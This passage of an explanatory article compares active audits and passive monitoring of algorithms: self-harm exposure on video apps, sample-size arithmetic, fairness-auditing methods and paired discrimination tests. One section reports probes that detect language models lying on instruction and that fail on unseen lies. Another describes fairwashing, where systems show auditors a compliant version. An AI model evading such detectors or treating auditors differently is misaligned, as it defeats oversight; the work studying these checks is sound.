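# Active Audits and Passive Monitoring of Algorithmic Systems: What Each Can Show About Harm

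## What active audits and passive monitoring are

*The DSA's Blind Spot* (2026), a study of advertising to minors on TikTok, gives the common definition of an algorithm audit: a systematic assessment of the negative impacts an algorithmic system may have on people's rights and interests, and of the features or situations that produce them. Researchers have audited video feeds, search engines, hiring software and chatbots, usually from outside the company that runs the system. Their two basic methods are active audits and passive monitoring.

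In an active audit, the auditor chooses the inputs to a deployed system (one already in public use) and records its outputs. In passive monitoring, the researcher records what the system does in ordinary use without choosing the inputs. "Active" and "passive" here describe what the researcher does, but some health research applies the same words to the user. *Algorithmically driven exposure to online self-harm content* (Bear, Soneson and colleagues, 2026) calls a teenager's exposure "passive" when the teenager came across the content without looking for it and "active" when the teenager searched for it or received it from someone.

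### One app studied twice

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (Meßmer and Degeling, 2023) shows how an auditor can turn a vague risk, such as harm to "mental well-being", into something testable. In its example, the auditor names an affected person (a young adult in a personal crisis), a harm (excessive exposure to self-harm content), a part of the platform (the recommender system, which picks and orders what each user sees) and a wider consequence (more mental health crises among young adults).

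An active audit of the app would use test accounts, also called sock puppets, that pose as ordinary users. The auditor might open forty accounts, give each the age of 13, and pick twenty at random to linger on sad videos while the other twenty scroll past everything at the same speed. After a week, the auditor counts the self-harm videos in each feed. Because the auditor chose the lingering accounts at random, a large gap between the two groups points to the way the app responds to lingering. People vs Big Tech's *TikTok's parental controls fail to protect children* describes a campaign group's small study of this kind, which used four UK accounts posing as 13-year-olds.

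The forty accounts could not be used to estimate how many real teenagers see such videos, because the count would depend on the script. In *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (2026), a test-account study of TikTok, accounts that engaged with mental-health videos soon had feeds full of them, while the number fell sharply for accounts that avoided them. Test accounts do not measure how many real 13-year-olds behave like either script.

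A passive study would use data from the teenagers themselves. In data donation, users give researchers their own records or feeds through an export file, browser extension or screenshots. Any TikTok user can request an export file under data protection law, and according to the research agency Revealing Reality, it lists every video the user watched in a given period and when. A researcher could collect several hundred of these files, classify the videos, and calculate the prevalence of the harm, which is the share of teenagers who saw self-harm content in a month.

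*Digital Data Donation With Adolescents* (Yap, Skeggs and colleagues, 2025) reports a two-week trial with 358 people aged 13 to 18, of whom 65.8% donated TikTok data. If teenagers with the most troubling feeds are less likely to donate, estimates of harmful exposure based on donated feeds will be too low. This is selection bias, an error that arises because the people observed differ from those the researcher wants to describe. Studies of donated feeds are also prone to confounding, where a third factor affects both the supposed cause and the outcome. For example, a depressed teenager may spend more time on the app and also search for self-harm videos, so heavy use and exposure rise together even if the recommender doesn't increase exposure.

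Other passive sources show less of the feed. Ofcom, the UK's online-safety regulator, had monitoring software installed on the devices of children aged 8 to 14 for its *Children's Passive Online Measurement*. The study covers which sites and apps they visit and for how long, so it would show the hours spent on the video app but not which videos they watched. A research API gives approved researchers data from a platform, but the platform controls which data it includes.

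### Inside, outside and the black box

External auditors, who work outside the company and do not answer to it, conducted both studies of the video app. Such auditors include researchers, journalists, campaign groups and regulators. Meßmer and Degeling call their audits third-party, audits by the company's own staff first-party (or internal), and audits by contractors whom the company pays and gives inside access second-party. Contractors see more than outsiders do but have less credibility. When academics audited the screening software of Pymetrics, a hiring company, critics objected that the company had funded them and that the audit covered only technical matters.

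External auditors usually have only black-box access, meaning they can see a system's inputs and outputs but not its code, data or internal workings. This can be enough for a simple classifier, since the auditor can feed it a fixed set of cases. A personalised feed is harder to audit because it responds to an account's whole history, which its own earlier recommendations helped to shape (Morosini, Cen and colleagues, 2026, *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*). The auditor cannot rewind an account and run it again with a different user age, so the nearest substitute is a second account that has a different user age but behaves in the same way.

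Black-box access also allows fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors a compliant version of a system while users get a different one. Meßmer and Degeling warn that some recommender systems might detect test accounts and treat them differently. Donated feeds avoid this problem because they come from real users, although any export file still comes from the company.

### From housing tests to algorithm audits

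Active audits predate online platforms. In the 1970s, economists at the US Department of Housing and Urban Development developed what they called the audit study to detect racial discrimination in housing, and researchers later used it widely to study employers. *Auditing Algorithms* (Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues, 2014) describes two forms of the method. In one, the in-person audit, hired testers apply for the same job or ask for the same mortgage. But any two testers differ in more than race, and a tester who expects discrimination may subtly provoke it.

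The second form, the correspondence test, avoids most of that trouble. The researcher sends employers equally good résumés and randomly assigns the names, such as "Emily" or "Lakisha". This is a paired test, in which the researcher submits two inputs that are identical except for one trait and checks whether the outcomes differ. It approximates the counterfactual, which is what would have happened to the same applicant had that trait been different.

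Sandvig and colleagues proposed adapting the housing audit to internet platforms, and noted that the target changes. A housing audit covered many landlords and estimated how common discrimination was among them, so no single landlord mattered much. An algorithm audit usually has one target, such as Google's search engine. On a single platform the variation is among users, and test accounts are not a sample of users, so an active audit can't estimate prevalence the way a housing audit could by sampling landlords.

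Their paper sets out five designs, which fall at different points between active and passive.

| Design | What the researcher does | Active or passive |
|---|---|---|
| Code audit | Reads the program or a description of it | Neither, until the auditor runs data through the code |
| User survey ("noninvasive user audit") | Asks users what they saw, or collects records of their normal use | Passive |
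| Scraping audit | Sends a site repeated automated requests and saves the results | Mixed |
| Test accounts ("sock puppet audit") | Runs programs that pose as users | Active |
| Hired users ("crowdsourced" or "collaborative audit") | Recruits people to carry out set tasks and save the results | Active in the 2014 version, often passive since |

Code audits have a precedent from 1984, when US regulators made airline booking systems disclose their ranking criteria after American Airlines had used its own system, SABRE, to favour its own flights. But reading code is seldom enough to determine how a modern system behaves, because the behaviour also depends on the data. Even after Reddit published part of its ranking algorithm, expert programmers disagreed in public about what that part did. Some resorted to an active test, feeding it data and watching the result.

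User surveys cost little and do not interfere with the system being studied, but they depend on users remembering accurately and answering honestly. Sandvig and colleagues cite error rates as high as 50% on survey questions where respondents feel pressure to give a certain answer. Users may also fail to notice the harm. *When Youth Enter the Algorithmic Wild* (2026), a study of the Chinese video apps Douyin and Kwai, reports that many adolescents mistook harmful videos for normal entertainment. Browser extensions and donated files avoid the reliance on memory.

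Scraping is partly active and partly passive, because the researcher chooses the requests but otherwise records what the site displays. Meßmer and Degeling call it "mostly passive". It involves no random assignment, so it is about as weak as a survey for establishing causes. A scraper could count the self-harm videos under a given search term on the video app, but it wouldn't show whose feeds they reach. Later lists add the API audit, which queries a platform's own data channel and also falls between active and passive.

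The meaning of "crowd-sourced audit" has changed. Sandvig and colleagues meant paying people to run the same predetermined searches from different places. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Technical methods for regulatory inspection of algorithmic systems in social media platforms* (2021) describes real users who record what they see while using a platform, and Meßmer and Degeling use the term for data donation. Readers therefore have to check who chose the inputs to know which kind of study the term refers to.

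### Four questions about harm

Public arguments about harmful algorithms tend to run four questions together.

An active audit is best suited to finding out whether a system can do a particular harm. If the recommender shows a self-harm video to one account posing as a 13-year-old, and the auditor has a sound record of it, then the system can do that harm. Finding no such video proves much less, since an account following a different script might have been shown one.

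Measuring how often real people encounter a harm requires passive monitoring of a representative sample. Bear and colleagues used a survey of pupils aged 11 to 18 in England. Of the 28,797 who answered the question, 34.5% said they had seen self-harm content online in the past month, and a little over half of those had seen it once or twice. The figure has the weaknesses of self-report, but test accounts cannot measure how often real pupils see this content.

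An active audit with random assignment is well suited to testing whether the algorithm caused the exposure, because that depends on what users would have seen without it. In the same survey, 66.2% of the exposed pupils who named a route said that the content came through feed suggestions, which is between a fifth and a quarter of everyone who answered. This is decent evidence about the route, but it does not show how much the same pupils would have seen in a feed ordered by date, or how far the feed was following their own viewing. The phrase "algorithmically driven" in the paper's title therefore goes somewhat further than the data. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of real Twitter use, makes a more cautious claim, presenting its results as a description of users' experience rather than a strict causal assessment.

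Morosini and colleagues put the difficulty in symbols. Let Y be the outcome, such as the share of self-harm videos in a feed. Let S be a signal that the platform can see, such as the user's stated age, and let π be the user's behaviour, the rule by which they like, follow or skip. The effect of stating an age of 13 instead of 18 is the difference in the expected outcome E when behaviour stays the same:

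E[Y | S = 13, π] − E[Y | S = 18, π]

A comparison of real 13-year-olds with real 18-year-olds gives something else:

E[Y | S = 13, π₁] − E[Y | S = 18, π₂]

The two groups also behave differently, so the result mixes the platform's response to age with its response to behaviour. Many test-account studies have the same flaw, because their "young" accounts follow a different script from their "old" ones. Choosing the inputs helps an auditor separate the two effects only if the auditor changes one input at a time.

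Even a clear result shows only what happens on the platform. Meßmer and Degeling distinguish the spread of content from its impact on people. Showing that a recommender promotes self-harm videos does not prove that the videos made anyone ill.

A paired test is suited to finding out whether a system treats groups differently. Passive data can help show whether one group experiences more harm, provided they cover enough people from each group. In the English survey, 42.4% of girls reported exposure, against 24.2% of boys. The app may treat girls differently, or girls may watch different videos, use different apps or report exposure more readily. A health service planning support for pupils might act on the gap whatever its cause. To find out whether the recommender responds to gender, an auditor would need accounts that behave alike and differ only in stated gender.

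### Uncovering a risk and measuring one

Sandvig's list sorts studies by how the researcher gets the data, while *How to investigate algorithmic-driven risks in online platforms and search engines?* (Panigutti, Fano Yela and colleagues, 2025) sorts them by purpose. Most of the team worked at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, and they had in mind the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. Their review identifies four kinds of study.

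Reverse engineering studies work out which inputs affect a system's output. One study ran twin TikTok profiles that differed in one respect and found that following an account influenced recommendations most. Interface design studies examine how layout influences users. On YouTube, for example, a downvote does not cancel an upvote, so a provocative comment can still rise to the top. The other two kinds, risk-uncovering and risk-measuring studies, matter most for evidence of harm.

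A risk-uncovering study starts by chance, when a user notices something odd about a service, forms a theory, tests it and tells others. Booking.com users did this when their low review scores came out higher than what they had given. Journalists work in a similar way but more systematically, and their evidence ranges from single testimonies to large tests. A risk-measuring study starts with an already identified risk. The researcher chooses the outcome to count, the factor to test, the confounders to control for and the baseline for comparison, and aims for statistically robust figures.

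Studies with either purpose can use either design. The Wall Street Journal and Bloomberg both investigated TikTok's effect on children's mental health, and Panigutti and colleagues class both investigations as risk-uncovering, though the Journal used automated accounts and Bloomberg interviewed experts and affected users. Risk-measuring studies may be experiments or may analyse historical data without interacting with the system, so the category includes both studies of how often a harm occurs and studies of whether the algorithm causes it. Answering one question well may not help much with the other.

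Suppose a mother finds self-harm clips from the video app on her son's phone, and a reporter then reproduces the finding on three test accounts. They have uncovered a risk. If the reporter tried ten profiles and wrote about the worst, that is a fair way to expose a risk, but it doesn't show how common the problem is. A study measuring that would have to define a self-harm video beforehand and report the results for all ten profiles.

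Measurement has the opposite weakness, since it can count only what someone has thought to define. *Everyday Algorithm Auditing* (Shen, DeVos and colleagues, 2021) describes a team that spent many months removing gender and racial bias from an image-captioning system and learned only after release that it labelled mosques and synagogues as "churches". Users caught the error in everyday use after the planned tests had missed it. Users are less reliable at noticing harm that seems normal to them, as it did to many of the adolescents on Douyin and Kwai.

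## What each design can establish, and how many observations it takes

An active audit and a passive study of the same system usually estimate different quantities, so their results can differ without either being wrong. A few dozen tests are enough to answer some questions about harm, while others require tens of thousands of observations of real use.

### What each design estimates

An active audit of a personalised system estimates the effect of changing a signal from s₀ to s₁ (for example, a stated age from 18 to 13) while behaviour, π, stays the same. Morosini and colleagues write this effect as E[Y | s₁, π] − E[Y | s₀, π], where E is an average over all the feeds the platform could have produced for such an account. Each account yields only one of those feeds, so the auditor has to run many accounts with each value of the signal and compare the averages.

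In passive data the two groups' behaviour (π₁ and π₀) differs as well, so the gap between them has two parts:

E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀] = (E[Y | s₁, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₁]) + (E[Y | s₀, π₁] − E[Y | s₀, π₀])

The bracket in which only s changes is the platform's response to the signal, and the one in which only π changes is its response to behaviour.

Suppose, for illustration, that self-harm videos make up 6% of the feeds of real 13-year-olds and 2% of the feeds of real 18-year-olds. A passive study would report a gap of four percentage points. If an account with a stated age of 18 that behaved like the 13-year-olds would get 5%, then one point of the gap comes from the stated age and three come from behaviour. An active auditor can measure that 5%, the counterfactual, by creating the account. Passive researchers can estimate it only if some real 18-year-olds behave like 13-year-olds and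 the data record that behaviour well enough to find them.

The result of an active audit holds only for the behaviour the auditor chose. When Morosini and colleagues ran test accounts on X, the same change in signal raised exposure to some content for one type of user and lowered it for another.

Prevalence is a different kind of average. Divide real use into types of session, and let wₖ be the share of sessions that are of type k and pₖ the chance that such a session contains the harm. Then

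prevalence = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃ + …

An active audit can estimate pₖ for any type the auditor thinks to build. It cannot estimate the shares wₖ, however many tests it runs, because they describe what users do. A passive study of a random sample estimates the whole sum directly, but the sample contains few sessions of the rare types.

By choosing the inputs, an auditor can establish how one particular system responds to them. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare the kinds of access that a company could give an auditor. The same training data or training method can produce many different models, so inspecting either rarely shows how the finished system behaves. Submitting an input and recording the output does show this for that input, and the auditor can test situations that no user has yet met. Cen and Alur go further and call the results of such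 tests "guaranteed to be faithful" to behaviour in practice, which is true only if the system responds to an auditor as it does to everyone else.

New York City's Local Law 144 requires a yearly bias audit of automated hiring tools, and rules from 2023 require auditors to use historical data from real applicants. Auditors may use test data only when there is too little historical data for a "statistically significant" result, a phrase the rules leave largely unexplained. Historical data show the selection rates for real applicants but do not separate the tool's response to sex or race from its response to other differences between the groups. The rules also forbid auditors to infer an applicant's missing race or sex, so a large file of applicants may contain few usable records.

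### A harm in one session in 10,000

Suppose a harm occurs in 1 of every 10,000 real sessions. If p is the rate of harm, the chance that n independent random sessions contain no case is (1 − p)ⁿ. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, a researcher needs

n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.0001, this comes to 29,956 sessions, or about 30,000. A handy approximation for rare events is 3 divided by p.

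Suppose that all the harm occurs in one rare type of session, and that 5% of those sessions are harmful. An auditor who can construct sessions of that type needs only 59 of them for the same 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once.

This type makes up 0.2% of real use, so a 5% rate within it gives an overall prevalence of 1 in 10,000 (0.002 × 0.05 = 0.0001). The 59 tests cannot measure that share. If it were 20%, the test results would be the same, but the prevalence would be 1 in 100.

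The active audit needs fewer sessions only because the auditor knows which type to test. A random sample of 30,000 sessions contains about 60 of the rare type, so the passive researcher finds the harm with about as many relevant sessions as the active auditor used. The other 29,940 are needed because the passive researcher doesn't know which type matters. If real use consisted of 500 types, each with a 0.2% share, and the auditor didn't know which one was harmful, testing each type 59 times would take 29,500 sessions, about as many as the random sample.

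Measuring a rate takes far more data than finding one case. To estimate a prevalence of 1 in 10,000 to within a fifth of its value, with 95% confidence, a researcher needs about 96 cases, and so about 960,000 randomly sampled sessions. Estimating the 5% rate with the same relative precision takes about 1,800 constructed tests. Estimating the 0.2% share takes about 48,000 sessions, which have to come from records of real use. Those records need to include only each session's type, not whether harm occurred.

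An auditor who runs 59 tests on one rare type of session and finds no harm can say with 95% confidence that the harm rate for that type is below about 5%, but learns nothing about other types. A researcher who samples 30,000 sessions at random and finds no harm can say with the same confidence that the overall rate is below about 1 in 10,000. The rate for the rare type could still be close to 5%, because only about 60 of the sampled sessions were of that type.

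These figures assume that the sessions are independent and that the researcher recognises every case, but neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. Thirty thousand sessions from 300 heavy users carry less information than one session each from 30,000 people, and 59 tests on a single account are not independent if earlier tests affect the platform's later responses. Classification errors matter more when the harm is rare. Software that wrongly flags 1% of harmless sessions would raise about 300 false alarms in 30,000 sessions that contain three real cases.

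The amount of evidence needed also depends on who has to provide it. Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test in which the null hypothesis represents a legal presumption. If the law presumes that a system meets a limit of 1 harm in 10,000 sessions, a regulator has to find enough cases of harm to overturn the presumption. If the law presumes that the system exceeds the limit, the company has to produce about 30,000 sessions without harm. A sample of 1,000 sessions without harm wouldn't meet the burden of proof for either side, since a system exactly at the limit would produce such a sample about 90% of the time.

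### Choosing queries that narrow the answer

Auditors of hiring, lending and moderation software often want to measure a fairness gap rather than count rare harms. One common measure, the demographic parity gap, is the share of one group that gets a favourable decision minus the share of another. The simplest method is to draw random people from each group, submit their details to the system and subtract one rate from the other. The number of queries needed is proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the acceptable error. If both rates are near 50%, estimating the gap to within two percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 4,800 queries per group, and estimating it to within one point takes about 19,200.

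This gap includes the effects of any differences between the groups in income, experience or anything else the system uses. It therefore resembles the passive comparison above, even though the auditor submits the inputs. The auditor can estimate it only with inputs that resemble real ones. *Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022), which opened this line of research, assumes that the auditor already knows how real inputs are distributed.

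In their method, the auditor chooses each query based on earlier answers. The auditor starts with a family of models that must include the company's, and after each answer removes every model that would have answered differently. The auditor then picks the query that, in the worst case, leaves the fewest further queries to make. The auditor doesn't have to identify the company's exact model, and can stop once the largest and smallest fairness gaps among the remaining models are within 2ε of each other. The auditor then reports the midpoint of those two gaps, which is off by at most ε.

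Yan and Zhang prove that no deterministic method has a better worst case. But finding the best query at each step is computationally intractable, so they also give a practical randomised method.

How far an auditor can reduce the number of queries depends on the family of models. A linear classifier adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold. If it has d features and each group's features follow a normal distribution, an auditor with tolerance ε needs on the order of min(d, 1/ε²) queries, ignoring logarithmic factors. The method varies one feature at a time to find the value at which the decision flips. With 20 features and a tolerance of 0.01, that means 20 queries instead of 10,000, before constants and logarithms. Yan and Zhang prove that for some cases in very flexible families, every method needs at least on the order of 1/ε² queries. Large neural networks are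 flexible in this sense, so the auditor has no guarantee of needing fewer queries for them.

*Audit Me If You Can* (Hartmann, Pohlmann and colleagues, 2026) presents a later method, BAFA (Bounded Active Fairness Auditor), which tries to save queries on language models but gives up the firm guarantee. It measures the gap between groups in how reliably the system scores an actual positive above an actual negative. The auditor trains two small stand-in models that both roughly reproduce the scores seen so far, one with the largest gap those scores allow and the other with the smallest. The auditor then queries the texts on which the two models disagree most, retrains both models and repeats until the range between their gaps is narrow enough.

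Hartmann and colleagues compared this with stratified random sampling, which draws texts at random within each group. The table gives the average number of queries each method needed.

| System | Tolerated error | Stratified sampling | BAFA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.02 | 5,956 | 144 |
| Hate-speech classifier | 0.05 | 452 | 80 |
| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.02 | 1,748 | 340 |
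| GPT-4.1-mini, guessing occupations from biographies | 0.05 | 212 | 148 |

The largest saving, a factor of 41, was for the hate-speech classifier, which the researchers had made severely biased by flipping labels in its training data. This gave it a gap of about 0.14. The figure for random sampling is also very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 1,268 to 7,652. The fivefold saving on GPT-4.1-mini, a commercial model from OpenAI, is probably a better guide to what an outside auditor could expect. The last row is weak evidence because the real gap in that system was between 0.02 and 0.045, so with a tolerance of 0.05, an auditor who reported no gap at all would have counted as accurate.

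BAFA also requires a large pool of texts with correct labels and group membership (about 50,000 in each of these experiments) and enough computing power to retrain the stand-ins after every round. On the hate-speech classifier, the true gap lay inside BAFA's range more than 95% of the time. Coverage was lower on GPT-4.1-mini, which differs more from the stand-ins, and Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the range as a guarantee there. They still prefer a range to a pass or fail mark. An authority could declare a breach only when the whole range lies above the legal limit. They also distinguish this kind of audit from red teaming, in which testers look for as many failures as they can without estimating how common they are.

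*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, 2026) reduces what the company has to disclose. The auditor submits one person from each group at the same time, and the company returns only the difference between the decisions. For a loan decision and two groups, the answer is +1, 0 or −1. The average of these answers over real applicants equals the fairness gap, however the auditor pairs people up. The number of queries needed depends on how complicated the comparisons between groups can be, rather than on the complexity of the whole model. In favourable cases, this number grows only with the logarithm of the precision.

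They tested the method on models trained on three standard datasets: COMPAS (records of US criminal defendants), German credit applications and student grades. After 1,000 queries, its estimates were generally more accurate than those from random sampling or from first reconstructing the model. Reconstruction was almost exact, though, when the auditor's list of candidate models included the right one. On COMPAS, the new method's error was about 0.00002, against 0.00005 for Yan and Zhang's method. Both errors are too small to matter to any defendant, so confidentiality is the stronger argument for the new method. It can also show where a disparity is concentrated. On COMPAS, the disparity was larger for non-white people with several previous arrests, although this does not show that the arrests caused it.

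Ajarra and Basu point out that disparities among rare inputs barely affect the overall gap, which is why their auditor needs a pool of realistic inputs. This is the same problem as with the 0.2%. Even a method that needs far fewer queries can still depend on someone else's data about who uses the system.

These methods also depend on the same input always going to the same model, which is a reasonable assumption for a credit score or a toxicity filter but not for a personalised feed. An auditor could send 144 comments to a classifier in minutes, but creating 144 test accounts, each with a week of viewing history, would be a substantial project.

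### When the model changes

An audit describes the model that was running at the time, and even an accurate estimate may not hold for a later model. In one of Yan and Zhang's examples, a few random queries estimate the gap well, but a new model could agree with the old one on all of those queries and still have a very different gap. To rule this out, the auditor would have to query a number of inputs proportional to the size of the group.

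Their remedy is to choose queries so that all models consistent with the answers have nearly the same fairness gap. The company may then change its model as long as those answers stay the same. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, object that this may fix so many answers that the company can hardly change its model. They propose instead that the company tell the auditor which family of models it plans to move to. The auditor then looks for models in that family with the same fairness gap as the current one. The audit is "weak" if it finds one such model and "strong" if it finds all of them.

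Even a weak audit needs a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the tolerance, times a measure of how many different patterns of group treatment the new family of models can produce. If the family has unlimited flexibility, no finite sample is enough. For 1,000 candidate models, a tolerance of 0.05 and 95% confidence, the paper's upper bound is about 86,000 samples if one takes its constants literally.

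Real cases may need fewer samples than the bound suggests. Ajarra and Basu started with a simple statistical model and considered replacing it with a small neural network or a random forest (a set of decision trees). With 1,000 samples, the estimated gap was off by about 0.023 on COMPAS and 0.008 on the student data. Both errors are much smaller than the bound suggests, but larger than the tolerance of 0.005 that the paper reports meeting elsewhere.

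All of this requires a company to announce its updates and keep to what it announced. An outsider testing a live platform usually can't count on either. Running both arms of an experiment at the same time partly protects against this, because an update then affects both sets of accounts. The comparison remains fair during the study, but it may not describe the platform a month later.

### Trading queries against access and computing power

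Outside auditors often ask to see inside the model, and companies often refuse. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) tested when that access matters and when more queries or computing power could replace it. They simulated three audits. In each, the auditor was a neural network, called a probe, trained on examples with known answers.

The researchers varied three resources: access to the model, data (the number of queries), and compute (the size of the probe). Access ranged from the model's final output to its raw numerical score to its hidden layers, which are the calculations between input and output.

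In one audit, the probe estimated the demographic parity gap. Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on artificial data with five input features, deliberately giving them a wide range of gaps. The probe used between 4 and 100 queries to each classifier. A larger probe cut the average error by 0.02 to 0.10. When the probe was reasonably large, more queries cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas more access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. More access helped less because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information the auditor needs. The difficulty is collecting and using enough of them. BAFA similarly uses more computing power, on stand-in models, to reduce the number of queries.

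Detecting manipulation gave nearly the opposite result. In this test, a dishonest developer sometimes reported the model's response to a similar input, chosen because it produced the opposite decision. The probe had to tell honest responses from substituted ones across 1,500 small classifiers. Goyal and colleagues scored the probe by the chance that it would rank a random substituted response as more suspicious than a random honest one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

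With only the final yes or no, the auditor's score stayed at about 0.5 regardless of the number of queries or the size of the probe, because a bare "yes" contains no trace of the input that produced it. Access to the model's raw score added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer added 0.06, and the first hidden layer added another 0.05. The first layer probably helps because it is closest to the input and retains details that later layers discard. Extra queries helped up to about 100 per model, mostly when the probe had access to the hidden layers. Together, the gains from access raised the auditor's average score to only about 0.7, so access beyond the final answer was necessary for this task but did not make detection reliable.

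The remaining audit used four openly available language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters. The probe had to recognise replies in which a model had followed an instruction to lie. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the probe's score by 0.13 on average, and deeper layers added almost nothing. The probe scored 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. More transcripts could therefore make up for most, but not all, of the missing access to hidden layers.

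The probes did much worse on kinds of lies that were not in their training data. With full access and the most data, the average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind of lie, extra access made the results worse, perhaps because the probe had learned details specific to its training examples. An auditor who relied on the 0.99 score would badly overestimate how well the method works on a new kind of lie.

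The results for fairness gaps and manipulation come from small, fixed classifiers with five numerical inputs, so the same trade-offs may not hold for a hiring system that reads whole résumés or a feed that adapts to each user. The results also cover only one kind of manipulation, and a developer who knew about the probe might choose one that is harder to detect.

Real auditors would also lack much of what the simulated ones had. The probe for fairness gaps was trained on 1,155 classifiers whose true gaps the researchers had already measured, while an outsider usually has one system and doesn't know its true gap. The charts show the best of 64 runs for each combination of resources, so a single attempt would usually do worse. But better methods than these probes may exist, so higher scores may be possible. Goyal and colleagues intend the simulations as a guide to what auditors should ask for,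 and say that their curves do not represent every audit task.

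## Paired tests for discrimination in hiring, lending and advertising

Auditors usually use paired tests to find out whether a hiring, lending or advertising system treats two groups differently. Small mistakes in building or analysing the pairs can produce a false difference or hide a real one.

### How a paired test works

The auditor chooses a trait and a way to signal it, such as a first name for gender or a full name for race, and matches the applications on everything else. An employer who received the same résumé twice would become suspicious, so researchers testing human employers write two résumés of equal quality and swap the names between them at random. Over many pairs, any remaining difference between the résumés helps each group equally often. When a program scores one file at a time, the auditor can send it the same text twice and change only the name.

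The auditor also randomises order and timing, because an employer may fill the vacancy before the later application arrives, and a program that ranks several candidates may favour whoever is listed first. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026) found that five language models moved the first-listed candidate up by 0.11 places on average, an effect at least as large as any measured for race or gender in the same rankings. The auditor decides in advance what counts as success, such as an invitation to interview within 30 days, and records whether each application succeeds.

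Suppose an auditor sends out 1,000 pairs, each with one applicant from group A and one from group B, and gets these results:

| | B accepted | B rejected |
|---|---|---|
| A accepted | 180 | 45 |
| A rejected | 25 | 750 |

The acceptance rate is 22.5% for A and 20.5% for B, a gap of two percentage points. In 930 pairs both applicants got the same answer, so those pairs show no preference either way. If group made no difference, the other 70 should split about evenly. McNemar's test checks whether the actual split, 45 to 25, is too uneven to be chance:

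z = (45 − 25) / √(45 + 25) ≈ 2.4

A split at least this uneven would occur by chance less than 2% of the time. An analyst who ignored the pairing and treated the data as two separate samples of 1,000 would get a much weaker result:

z = (0.225 − 0.205) / √(2 × 0.215 × 0.785 / 1,000) ≈ 1.1

Under the second formula, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a quarter of the time. The formula uses the same data but counts differences between jobs as noise. Some employers invite almost everyone and others almost no one. Pairing removes that variation because both applicants in a pair apply to the same employer. With separate samples, the auditor would need nearly five times as many applications to measure the gap as precisely. Even the paired analysis leaves the size of the gap uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 0.4 to 3.6 points.

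The 25 pairs in which only B succeeded may reflect chance, or some employers may prefer group B. The test measures the average, so opposite preferences can cancel out.

### A large test of American employers

*Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022) is the leading recent test of human decisions. Kline, Rose and Walters sent more than 83,000 fictitious applications, with randomly assigned characteristics, to jobs at 108 of the largest US employers. Distinctively Black names lowered the chance of hearing from the employer by 2.1 percentage points.

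The gap varied widely between companies, with a standard deviation of 1.9 points. A company one standard deviation above the average would have a gap of about four points, and one standard deviation below, almost none. For gender, the average gap was not statistically significant, but the standard deviation between companies was 2.7 points because some favoured men and others favoured women. A study that reported only the average would have missed this. J-PAL's *Characterizing Firm-Level Discrimination in the United States*, a summary of the experiment, reports that gender-neutral pronouns and membership of an LGBTQ+ or political club made no significant difference.

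If many of these employers bought the same screening program, that program's gap could replace a hundred different employers' gaps, which is a good reason to test the program itself.

### From name searches to paired advertisements

The early tests of algorithms concerned advertising. In 2013, Latanya Sweeney searched Google for people's names and found that ads suggesting an arrest record were more likely to appear with names given mainly to Black babies. Datta and colleagues used a tool they built, AdFisher, and found that Google accounts with the gender set to female were shown fewer ads for high-paying jobs. Imana, Korolova and Heidemann (2021) point out in *Auditing for Discrimination in Algorithms Delivering Job Ads* that neither method could separate the effect of the platform's algorithm from other causes, such as competition between advertisers.

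An online ad reaches people in two stages. In targeting, the advertiser chooses who is eligible to see it. In delivery, the platform decides which of those people see it by running an auction for each ad slot. The result depends on the bids and on how relevant the platform predicts each ad will be to that person. An advertiser who targets men and women equally can still reach mostly men, for instance because other advertisers have bid up the price of reaching women.

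Ali, Sapiezynski and colleagues (2019), in *Discrimination through optimization*, isolated the effect of Facebook's ad delivery by spending more than $8,500 on hundreds of ads, keeping the targeting identical and changing one thing at a time. When they changed only the budget, the audience went from over 55% men for the lowest-budget ads to under 45% men for the highest-budget ads. Content had a much larger effect. Bodybuilding ads could reach an audience over 80% male, and cosmetics ads one over 90% female.

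One experiment showed that the skew did not depend on how users reacted. The researchers made stereotypically male and female pictures over 98% transparent, so that people saw a blank white square but software could still read the image. Facebook still delivered the ads differently, which suggests that it had classified the pictures automatically. Among ads for real jobs, the audience was 90% male and 72% white for one lumber ad, 85% female for one supermarket cashier ad, and 75% Black for one taxi ad. These are the most extreme cases, and Ali and colleagues say that the results describe only their own ads, not job ads in general.

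Imana and colleagues designed their 2021 study to test a possible defence of skewed ad delivery on Facebook, that the platform was matching job ads to qualified people. They advertised pairs of jobs that required similar qualifications but had different workforces, such as delivery driver at Domino's, where most drivers are men, and at Instacart, where most are women. The two ads ran at the same time to the same audience, so a surge of men online would affect both. Facebook's delivery was skewed by gender in a way that qualifications could not explain. The same method found no skew on LinkedIn.

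### What Meta changed, and what later audits found

These experiments describe Facebook as it was in 2021 or earlier. In a 2019 settlement, the company agreed to stop advertisers from targeting housing, job and credit ads by age or gender. The settlement did not cover ad delivery, and in June 2022 the US government sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, over its delivery of housing ads. According to the Justice Department's case page, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, Meta settled within days, paid the maximum legal penalty of $115,054 and agreed to build what it calls the Variance Reduction System.

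The system compares each group's share of an ad's views with that group's share of all ad views among eligible users over the previous 30 days. The "variance" is half the sum of the differences:

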